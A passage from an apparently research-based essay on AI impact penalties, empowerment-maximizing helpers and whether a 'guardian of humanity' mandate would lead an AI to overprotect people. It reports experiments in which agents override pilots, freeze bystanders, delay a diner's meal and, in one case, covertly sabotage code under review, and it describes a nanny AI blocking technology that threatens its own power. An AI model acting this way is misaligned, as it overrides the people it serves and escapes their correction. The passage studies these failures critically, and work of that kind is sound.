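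A toy example supports his doubt. Suppose the state of the world is just whether a pedestrian is alive or dead, and whether a pigeon is dead or on one of nine perches. That makes 20 states, all reachable while both are alive. Running over the pedestrian makes 10 of them unreachable, while running over the pigeon makes 18 unreachable, because only the two states with a dead pigeon remain. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for killing the pedestrian and 0.9 for killing the pigeon.

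Krakovna's claim would probably hold under a realistic description, which would distinguish far more things that can happen to a living person than to a living pigeon. But somebody has to choose the description, and that choice requires a judgment about what matters.

Turner separated two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop a very capable agent from gaining too much power, and he thought that a clean solution to this problem, if there is one, won't need information about what people value. The other is to prevent side effects in general. He thought designers could get a long way without that information here too, but that a full solution would need it. Some effects are bad only because of what people value, as with pigeons and cats. Others happen too far away to affect the agent's options. If the agent causes a vase to break on the other side of the planet, its own options hardly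 change, so attainable utility won't reflect the loss.

Krakovna replied that she had never meant to rule out human judgments, only to use as few as possible. An agent might learn much of what it needs to weight the states by observing how people have arranged their surroundings, without explicit instruction. Holtman answered that such a measure would still be full of human judgments, only obtained indirectly. Even a rule that the world should stay close to its present condition reflects everything people have already done to it. Holtman acknowledged that by then their positions were closer than they had first appeared.

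Stuart Armstrong and Krakovna reached a similar position when discussing a robot that could kick over a bucket of water on its way to the other end of a pool. Whether the spill matters depends on what was in the bucket and how urgent the errand is. Armstrong argued, and Krakovna agreed, that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect.

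This conclusion seems right, but "some" may still be a lot. Schimpf and Fluri point out that people can assign carefully considered values to only a small share of the world's possible states. The weights for the rest would have to come from a general rule, and a designer who got that rule wrong might not find out until the agent had acted on it.

In their one remaining disagreement, Holtman thought that the dangerous kind of power-seeking begins when at least two parties with different goals share a world, so a theory of it needs a model with at least two players. Turner thought the simplest workable design would only have to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without measuring anyone else's power.

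### Attainable utility in a larger world

The exact form of relative reachability requires the reachability between every pair of states. A billion states would give about a billion billion pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues call the computation intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggest using a representative set of states instead, though choosing that set is another judgment about what matters. Schimpf and Fluri add that the agent must observe the whole state of the world, and that it must learn the reachabilities during a warm-up period when nothing yet protects its surroundings.

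*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game on a large grid where cells live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The game environments had billions of states, compared with dozens in earlier tests. The agent earned points for building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones. A score hidden from the agent measured damage to green cells by comparing their final arrangement with the one that would have developed without the agent.

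The penalty used one auxiliary goal, which was learned rather than written by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the reward for that goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could do on the goal, and 3.9 million steps learning its task with a penalty for changing that ability. The table compares it with an agent that had no penalty.

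| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal protected the green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the agent's prospects for many goals, so the damage will affect almost any goal the penalty uses. They had no good explanation for why four or eight goals worked less well than one. The agents in the table played the same eight levels they had trained on, but in a separate test the penalty also reduced side effects when every episode used a new level.

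The penalty's weight still had to be set correctly. It was normally raised gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

These experiments did not test interference with people. Turner and colleagues say they neither assume nor model another agent, and the hidden score covers only green cells. The closest they came was a comparison agent that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting condition. In the three tasks where little changed on its own, this agent did less damage than the unpenalized agent but earned less reward than the agent with the attainable utility penalty. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. An agent with this penalty has a reason to stop new cells from appearing, but the paper doesn't report whether this one tried. *SafeLife 1.0* had suggested play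 with several agents as a promising next step.

### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* takes the same penalty out of reinforcement learning. Instead of attainable rewards, it uses scores from a group of overseers, which can be small language models. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

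Δ(s, a) = Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ·Δ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating. It then adjusts the weight:

λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it did not, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a step without one lowers it by 0.005, so one violation in twenty steps leaves λ with no net change. The paper proves that the long-run violation rate converges to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action never causes a violation and that the system observes violations accurately.

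In one experiment, a coding agent had secret instructions to sabotage its most thorough solution about half the time, and weaker models that saw only part of the code reviewed its work. With a target of 5%, the system chose a sabotaged solution in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% with no penalty. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the default, a minimal attempt, would have solved 12.0%, so the penalty removed most of the agent's improvement over the default.

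A gridworld experiment compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one. The agent had to cross a grid without harming creatures whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. The adjustable version earned 70 points and the fixed one 62, at nearly equal violation rates of about 23%. In a winter trial, the fixed version stood still for up to 33 steps at a time and visited 19 cells. The adjustable version visited 36 cells but did more harm.

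The method controls how often violations happen over a long run. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, as the paper acknowledges.

None of these experiments measured whether the penalty led an agent to stop people from doing things. The closest were two text adventure games, where one of five overseers scored respect for other characters' autonomy. With a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other. But these totals cover 13 kinds of violation, none of which is simply preventing someone from making a harmless choice.

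In theory, the penalty should not reward interference as long as λ is positive, because the default action always has a penalty of zero. But the general algorithm lets λ fall below zero after a run of clean steps, and the agent then gains by departing from the default. The version in the coding experiment prevents this by keeping λ at or above zero.

The penalty also counts improvements as deviations. If the autonomy overseer gives the default action 5 out of 10, an action that scores 9 adds as much to the penalty as one that scores 1.

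## Protecting people's options instead of the agent's

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure the agent's own options, so the diner's meal can count as a loss. One remedy is to measure the diner's options instead. Taking the dish away would then reduce those options, so the agent would have a reason to leave the dish alone.

### Control over what happens next

Most work on this idea starts from empowerment, the measure of control over what happens next, which dates from 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

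E(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, S′ is the state after the last action, and H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

A person who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. If the doors are locked, the person has none. The person also has none if a machine carries them into a room at random, because all four rooms are possible but the person's actions don't affect which one they end up in.

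Krakovna and colleagues expected that an agent maximizing its own empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would also interfere with people. They did not test this, but the restaurant example makes it plausible. If the agent could put the dish in any of four places, the dish gives it 2 bits of control, which it loses when the diner eats the dish. Krakovna and colleagues said it was unclear how to define an empowerment measure without this incentive to interfere.

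Measuring the diner's empowerment instead of the agent's gives a different result. The diner can eat the sushi or leave it, which is 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent that removes the dish reduces this to zero. But the diner also reduces it to zero by eating the sushi.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues built helpers that maximize a person's empowerment. They add a term to the helper's ordinary reward:

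reward = R + c · E_human

The weight c sets how much the person's control matters. The helper never has to guess what the person is trying to do, which is the main attraction of the method. Du and colleagues compare a robot that clears a blocked hallway with one that carries the person down it, and their method is meant to produce the first.

In the first experiment, a simulated person stood in the center of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The helper could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. Other helpers tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each kind of helper had 100 trials.

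| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring helpers failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helpers no further information. The empowerment helper was slower but never got stuck.

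In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change their commands. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the copilot's bonus depended on how widely the lander's final position varied across ten random simulated flights. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus.

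That result depended on giving the bonus a very small weight, 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, while landing ends the game. The copilot was preserving the pilot's options by preventing the pilot from landing, which was the pilot's goal. The bonus was a rough stand-in for empowerment, but I expect empowerment itself would cause the same problem if the helper gave it enough weight.

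### One person's helper and another person's obstacle

In *AvE*, the assistant has only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant does not serve. It uses effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines as the information that a person's actions give about future states while the person interacts with the robot. Effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves, so it leaves out the maximum in the formula above.

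Let J_B be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. An assistant with policy π disempowers the bystander if

J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π) > 0

where π_ref is a reference policy. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. A simulated user and bystander walked toward goals that moved whenever they reached them, and boxes could block their way. One type of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

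| What the assistant could do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row resembles the feared case of a clingy agent holding people still. In a layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations assumed the bystander would move at random. Neither assistant had an impact penalty, so this isn't formally an interference incentive. The reason to freeze the bystander came from the task of helping the user.

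Other bystanders lost control in less dramatic ways. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. The percentages therefore include some failures to help as well as harm the assistant caused.

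An obvious fix is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. In those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and otherwise made no significant difference. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighted both people equally, and the researchers note that there is no agreed way to choose better weights. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) had already made this kind of weight adjustable. Its agents add other agents' expected future rewards to their own, and their behavior in gridworlds ranges from self-centered to selfless depending on the weight.

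### A measure of everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that covers a whole population. They define power as the ability to attain many possible goals, whether or not the person has any of them now. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. For each goal g, a person's capability C_g is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is the discounted probability of attaining it, given how the person and the robot will really behave. The power of one person, and then of everyone together, is

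I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The first sum is over goals and the second over people. ζ is above 1, which favors reliable options. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The parameter ξ protects people who have little power. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and ξ is 1. Each contributes ½ to the second sum, for a total of 1. If the robot takes away one person's last bit, that person alone contributes 1, so total power falls no matter how much the other person gains. This would stop a helper from trapping one bystander to benefit one user.

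It would not protect the bystander if enough other people gained. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to zero bits and the other two gain enormously, the sum falls to just over 1, which counts as an improvement. According to the 2026 paper, the protection holds against gains to k other people when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would need a ξ of about 20.

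The 2025 paper includes a small test with one simulated person behind a locked door and a robot that did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the room contained nobody else and nothing that the person might want to use up. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

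In their model, having more choices doesn't always give a person more power. Someone who makes mistakes may do worse with many choices, so the robot offers roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) of them, where β measures how rational the person is. With β and ζ both at 2, the robot offers about six choices and would leave out a seventh even if it were the one the person wanted.

### The diner who wants to eat

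When a person wants to give up an option permanently, whether a helper resists depends partly on whether its measure of the person's options accounts for its own resistance. The Lunar Lander bonus did not account for this, because it was calculated from random flights in which the copilot never overrode anyone. A helper with a similar measure could pull the plate away whenever the diner reached for it and still count the meal as one of the diner's options.

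Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using the robot's actual policy to determine which goals the diner can attain, so eating is not among them if the robot will never let the diner eat. They conclude that their robot may ask for confirmation before an irreversible act but will eventually obey. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without confirmation, the discounted chance of getting what the person wants is 0.891. It is 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks once.

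That calculation assumes the robot doesn't care about the person's later power. A robot that does has another reason to wait, because the person keeps the choice until the robot obeys. The 2025 paper reports that a more patient robot asks more often.

A simple model suggests how long the delay could get. The diner asks to eat at every step, and the robot agrees with probability p. The only possible goals are for the sushi to be uneaten and for the diner to have eaten it. The formula for I gives the diner's power before the meal, with γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2. I then add up the bits over time, which is simpler than the long-term formula in either paper.

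| Chance that the robot agrees at each step | Average number of steps before the meal | Power per step before the meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.99 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 10 | 0.87 bits | 9 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 0.32 bits | 32 bits |
| 0% | never eats | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The robot gets no reward if it refuses forever, so it eventually serves the meal. But it gets much more reward by making the diner wait a hundred steps than by serving the meal at once.

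Effective empowerment has a different fault, which is that it would give the least protection to people with the firmest preferences. If the diner always eats the sushi, knowing his action tells us nothing new, so he has no effective empowerment over the meal. A helper could take his plate away without reducing the measure.

### Contracts and operations

A binding contract usually creates options as well as closing them. Suppose a student could enter any of eight careers, and a contract rules out five of them but pays for training that opens ten others. A helper that counts options has a reason to press her to sign, even if the career she wants is one of the five. The same helper has a reason to discourage a man from entering a monastery for life, even though giving up the other lives he might lead may be much of why he wants to enter.

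The helper might add an escape clause as a compromise, but that can destroy the contract's value. A bank will not lend on good terms to someone who can walk away from the debt. Heitzig and Potham apply the same logic to the robot's own commitments, which increase human power because people can plan around them. A person's binding promise can also increase other people's power. A helper that measured everyone's options might therefore approve some contracts that it would oppose if it measured only the signer's.

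A helper that counts a patient's options can also oppose the patient's decision about an operation, whether the patient wants it or refuses it. Sterilization ends the possibility of having children, so a helper that gives this possibility a lot of weight will resist or delay the operation. Amputating a diseased leg may save a patient's life and keep thousands of other options open, so if the patient refuses, the same helper has a reason to push for it. Both patients know what they want, but the helper opposes them to preserve options they are willing to give up.

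Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result for self-harm. Their robot provides the means only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. Many people would want a helper to be careful there, but the robot applies the same kind of rule to another irreversible option, a button that would destroy it. According to the 2025 paper, the robot enables that button only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. It would usually leave a pause button working, because a pause removes its help only temporarily.

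### Rewarding the use of options

Options are valuable largely because people can use them, so we might give the helper a bonus of v whenever a person carries out a choice. In the restaurant, the helper would get v when the diner ate. If the bonus doesn't lose value over time, it doesn't affect the delay, because the helper gets the same v whether it serves the meal now or a hundred steps later.

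Discounting makes the helper serve the meal promptly only if the bonus, v, is very large. With γ at 0.99, the helper loses 1% of v by delaying one step but preserves about 1 bit of the diner's power for that step, so v has to be worth about 100 bits. A bonus that large also gives the helper a strong reason to urge people to eat, sign and book operations, because it gains 100 bits every time somebody uses up an option.

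We could limit the bonus to choices that people want to make. I think this removes most of the conflict, but the agent then needs to know what people want, and these methods were attractive because they didn't need that knowledge. *Be Considerate* has the same requirement, since it counts a diner's enjoyment of the meal as a gain only if the agent can estimate how much the diner values it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in the 2026 paper. The robot would start with no information about people's goals, learn about them by observation, and give more weight to the goals that seem more likely. It would soon support the diner who reaches for the sushi every day, but it would still have little evidence of what someone wanted when they made an unusual choice for the first time.

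### If the person might regret it

The argument for resistance is better when people may change their minds. A patient who wants to be sterilized at 25 may want children at 35. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the robot assumes that goals might change at any time and treats every possible goal as equally likely, so a wish that someone has held for ten years counts no more than a whim. A helper that estimated the chance of regret could instead ask for a short wait in some cases and none in others.

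A helper that allows for changing preferences would seem likely to be more careful about irreversible acts. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) tested this in very small games.

The robot could permanently remove connections between two or four locations while a simulated person's goal moved from one location to another. When the person acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took any when the person acted optimally.

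The first result is the opposite of what caution would suggest, possibly because closing a path stops an unreliable person from taking it, which may seem more useful when the goal keeps changing. The irreversible acts were the robot's, not the person's, so the result doesn't show how the robot would treat a patient's request. It does show that a helper that models changing preferences won't necessarily keep options open. If it also thinks people choose badly, it may narrow their choices.

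### Agency in conversations with language models

The helpers discussed so far act in grids and games. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether 20 language-model assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting. The benchmark has six parts with 500 simulated user messages each. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scores each reply by deducting points for specified faults.

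| Behavior | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoids manipulating the user's values | 41.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 37.2% |
| Corrects misinformation | 30.7% |
| Encourages learning | 30.5% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 12.8% |

The part on values is closest to the case of a person who gives up an option. A simulated user has an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant scores well if it accepts the priority and badly if it steers the user toward the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest average on this part, 23.3%, while Meta's averaged 56.2%. An assistant can support a user's agency in most respects and still push the user toward conventional choices.

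Some of the other scores depend on disputed judgments about what agency requires. In the part on important decisions, users explicitly ask the assistant to decide for them, and the assistant loses points if it does. The researchers argue that this protects the user's role as the source of the decision, but a user might reasonably see it as a refusal to help. They also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual people and the average of the others was lower, at 0.320.

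The benchmark provides little evidence about interference. Each test consists of one message and one reply, so the assistant cannot take a plate, block a door or delay an operation. The benchmark also does not compare the user's later choices with what the user would have done without the assistant. A model could score well by leaving a decision to the user in conversation and still obstruct that decision if it controlled the user's calendar or bank account.

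## The argument from toy penalties to a guardian of humanity

A guardian of humanity would control far more than one person's calendar, and it would have to look after everyone's future at once. The toy results suggest a way this could go wrong:

1. A guardian mandate scores the world by whether humanity's future stays open.
2. People make irreversible changes, and these close some futures.
3. An objective that counts a loss no matter who caused it gives the guardian a reason to prevent those changes.
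4. A very capable guardian can act on that reason cheaply.
5. So, unless the mandate separates acceptable losses from unacceptable ones, it favors overprotection.

Krakovna came close to this argument on AXRP when she warned that an agent with an interference incentive might try to control its environment so that people couldn't eliminate options. But she was talking about an agent with a faulty penalty, not a guardian. The first two steps are based on writing about existential risk, and the third is based on the gridworld experiments. The inference that joins the steps comes from neither source, and its strength depends on how well the analogy between a small grid and a civilization holds.

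### Humanity's potential as a set of open futures

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives the account of existential catastrophe that best fits the first step. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, treats such a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, which "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays locked into a terrible form.

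Kritika Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, reads him as defining potential by all the futures still open to humanity. She points out that these presumably include futures full of war and genocide, so on this definition extinction would be bad partly because it rules those out too. She suggests either counting only good futures or treating the loss of humanity's positive potential as what matters.

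A guardian that counted every future equally would be applying something like relative reachability to a whole civilization. If people made slavery permanently impossible, it would count that as a loss, because many futures would be ruled out. Nobody would want a guardian to do this, so a sensible mandate has to follow one of Maheshwari's suggestions, and then somebody has to tell the guardian which futures are good.

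Ord's account also differs from the toy penalties in a way that weakens the argument. A penalty on lost reachability grows with every state that becomes unreachable, but humanity can lose many possible futures without losing its potential. A town that floods a valley to make a reservoir closes some futures but doesn't lock humanity into a bad set of them, so a guardian with Ord's standard would object only if the reservoir made a catastrophe more likely. The first step is therefore more accurate if the guardian scores the world by the probability that humanity's future stays open. Most irreversible changes hardly affect that probability, but new technologies, changes to human biology and new political systems might, and people often care a great deal about those.

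Goertzel gives his AI nanny a list of goals instead of a single measure. It is supposed to keep dangerous technology in check and also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so it has reasons to promote some kinds of change. But one item on the list resembles the toy penalties more closely than anything in Ord does. It requires the nanny to block any technology that might stop it from doing the rest of its job. This rule protects the nanny's own abilities, much as relative reachability protects the agent's own options. Encryption that the nanny's surveillance couldn't read would threaten those abilities even if only doctors used it.

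*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is more about the powers a guardian would need than about the objective it would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that devastates civilization by default, for example by letting any individual destroy a city. He argues that to survive one, states may need to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction before it happens, and some form of global governance may have to make every state do so. He says he hasn't settled whether these powers would be desirable overall. They could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

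### When a guardian may overrule people

Ord does not propose an AI guardian. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, he advised against trying to slow technology down, because if one country held off, others might get ahead, and because campaigners would annoy the people they needed to convince. He thought caution would be fairly easy if humanity were playing a "single player game". A guardian with worldwide authority would bring humanity close to that situation, so these practical objections would not apply to it.

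In the same interview, Ord discussed whether humanity should direct its own evolution through genetic engineering. He hoped it would choose deliberately, "rather than just going gung-ho and letting people do whatever they want". A guardian with this view would have a reason to hold individuals back until humanity had decided. But Maheshwari observes that humanity seems to lack any procedure for making rational decisions as a group, so the wait could be very long.

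Goertzel is more direct about restricting people. He wants a system that will "protect us from ourselves and our technology", and he compares its supervision of human inventors to an intelligent person overseeing the creative projects of a room full of chimps. He also says he loves freedom and finds the idea odious but necessary, like government. His main safeguard is a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

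Bostrom's limit is narrower, since his argument supports a capacity to suppress activities that are "very strongly disapproved of by a very large supermajority of the population". He doesn't offer this as a rule for an AI, but if we treat it as one, it depends on how many people oppose the activity itself, whereas Goertzel's depends on how many oppose the guardian's intervention.

Suppose a guardian is considering whether to stop a line of research, and everyone either strongly wants it stopped or opposes any attempt to stop it. Let a strong majority be two thirds and a very large supermajority be nine tenths.

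| Share who want the research stopped | Goertzel's inhibition | Bostrom's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | guardian holds back | guardian holds back |
| 40% | guardian may stop it | guardian holds back |
| 70% | guardian may stop it | guardian holds back |
| 95% | guardian may stop it | guardian may stop it |

In the second row, Goertzel's nanny could end research that 60% of people want to continue. Its inhibition protects people only when they greatly outnumber their opponents, so it does little for minorities with unusual plans. Bostrom's limit protects a minority of more than a tenth, but it would also stop the guardian from acting on a danger that many people didn't yet recognize. Both rules to some extent separate acceptable losses from unacceptable ones, so neither writer proposes the bare mandate that the argument criticizes.

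### Which changes close futures

At a fine enough level of detail, nearly everything people do closes off some possible futures. *Low impact agency* gives the example of lifting a finger. This slightly alters the weather, which may eventually delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and history takes another course. A guardian that counted such losses would have a reason to object to nearly everything, including its own actions.

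Krakovna suggested on AXRP that a penalty should use the coarsest description of the world that still captures the differences people care about. This would let a guardian ignore most trivial actions, such as lifting a finger, but not inventions. In Bostrom's metaphor, inventions are balls that people can draw from an urn but can't put back. This applies to good inventions as well as terrible ones, so an objective that penalized every irreversible change would penalize the discovery of penicillin.

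Bostrom's own proposal is more selective. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for instance by discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers and encouraging better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A guardian that followed this principle would not oppose invention in general. But it would need some clue about what an invention was likely to do, since Bostrom notes that the principle makes no sense if whether a technology is dangerous or protective comes as a complete surprise.

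When there is little evidence about what an invention would do, the guardian's incentives differ from most people's. The invention might cure a disease, make life more enjoyable or have little effect. A guardian scored only on avoiding catastrophe gains from the invention only if it makes the world safer, and otherwise does best to prevent it from being made.

### From a reason to an intervention

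The agent in the sushi restaurant counted the diner's meal as a loss even though the diner caused it. A guardian has to count losses in the same way, because a pandemic is just as deadly if terrorists release it. This gives the guardian a reason to stop people, but other reasons can outweigh it, including some that come from the mandate itself. Closing every vaccine laboratory would prevent some accidents but leave everyone exposed to the next pandemic. Similarly, putting one authority in charge of the world would prevent some wars but create what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". A guardian that cared only about catastrophe would still have to weigh these dangers, and might leave the laboratories open.

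The guardian would have no such reason to permit a change with benefits unrelated to safety. Suppose a new drug would make people happier but had one chance in a billion of ending civilization. Only the risk matters under the mandate, so the guardian has a reason to ban the drug and no reason to allow it. The fifth step of the argument therefore depends on an assumption missing from the first four, that the mandate gives too little weight to what people lose when the guardian stops them.

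How often the guardian acted on such reasons would depend partly on the cost. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Goertzel's nanny would also control a massive force of robots, so it could act on what it saw.

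Even if monitoring is cheap, it can lead to a lot of unnecessary prevention. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. If the figure is exactly one in a million, a population of eight billion contains 8,000 such people. A system that detects all of them but wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand would also flag about eight million harmless people, or a thousand for each dangerous one. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the system could flag at most one harmless person in ten thousand.

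A more capable guardian could tell a chemist from a poisoner more reliably, and it might be able to leave a laboratory open and intervene only if somebody tried to release a pathogen. This is a good reason to doubt that greater capability always makes overprotection worse. But the guardian needs a reason to use its accuracy to spare harmless people. If its mandate is only to prevent catastrophes, a false alarm barely counts against it, while a single missed attack could mean complete failure. Waiting until the last moment keeps the laboratory open but adds some chance of acting too late. Bostrom warns that people might have only hours or days between learning of a danger and having to stop it, which favors acting early, when the evidence is weakest.

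### Protection as a task and as a penalty

The most serious objection is that the toy agent was never meant to protect the sushi. Its task was to reach a goal square, and a badly designed penalty gave it a reason to take the dish. A guardian, however, is meant to protect, and its builders would want it to prevent some things. The toy agent's accidental protection may therefore tell us little about deliberate protection.

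This objection succeeds completely under the formal definition of interference, which leaves out the task reward. Without its task, a guardian has no reason to protect anyone, so it has no interference incentive in that sense, even if it would close many laboratories when given the task.

The analogy still holds for how an objective measures loss. The starting-state baseline gave the agent the same reason to save the diner's sushi as to save the vase on the belt, though only saving the vase was right. Making protection the task would not teach the agent the difference. If a guardian's objective counts both the release of a pathogen and the spread of an unfamiliar way of life as losses, the guardian has a reason to prevent both, even if its builders were thinking only of the pathogen.

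A guardian's mistakes would also be harder to notice. An experimenter who sees an agent take the sushi knows that something is wrong, because the task gives the agent no reason to touch it. But a guardian that closes a laboratory may be doing exactly what its builders wanted. To find out, they would need to know what the laboratory would have done if it had stayed open, which the closure prevents them from seeing.

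The experiments with helpers are a better precedent in this respect. Yang and colleagues' assistants had no side-effect penalty, but they still froze bystanders because their task was to help someone else and gave no weight to the bystanders' freedom. A guardian could treat people similarly if its mandate covered humanity's survival but not what individuals wanted to do in the meantime.

### A guardian that understands what people value

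An advanced AI might know that the diner wants to eat. It would also be able to tell a vaccine laboratory from a terrorist's workshop, so it would not need a crude count of open futures. This objection removes many of the silliest cases, because a system clever enough to run worldwide surveillance would probably understand why people build bridges.

But a guardian that understands people's values will respect them only if its objective gives it a reason to. It could predict exactly how much people would resent a ban and use the prediction only to reduce their resistance. Its designers would have to specify whose values it should respect and how much weight to give them against the risk of catastrophe.

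According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that programming a safe nanny would be very hard. They suggest that it requires solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI, a system whose goals reliably fit human values. Goertzel, by contrast, thinks a nanny would be significantly easier to build than a Friendly AI, and he wants one to keep people safe while they work on the harder problem.

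If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, a nanny that fully respected human values would come too late to serve as a stopgap, because by then people could probably build a Friendly AI. A nanny built earlier would have to rely on a partial grasp of those values or on simpler rules, so the objection about understanding is weaker for the kind of nanny that could serve as a stopgap.

Even a partial grasp might be enough to prevent most obvious overprotection. The hard cases would be those where people disagree, or where a change is so new that their past choices are little guide to what they would want. Krakovna said on AXRP that many test cases for impact penalties could also test reward functions learned from people, where she thought the same tradeoffs would be present but less obvious. So a guardian trained on human judgments could have a version of the sushi problem that nobody had thought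 to look for.

Goertzel's remedy is to tell the nanny to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals. He concedes that it could misinterpret this instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny was switched on, when nobody could undo the mistake.

### Stagnation as a loss

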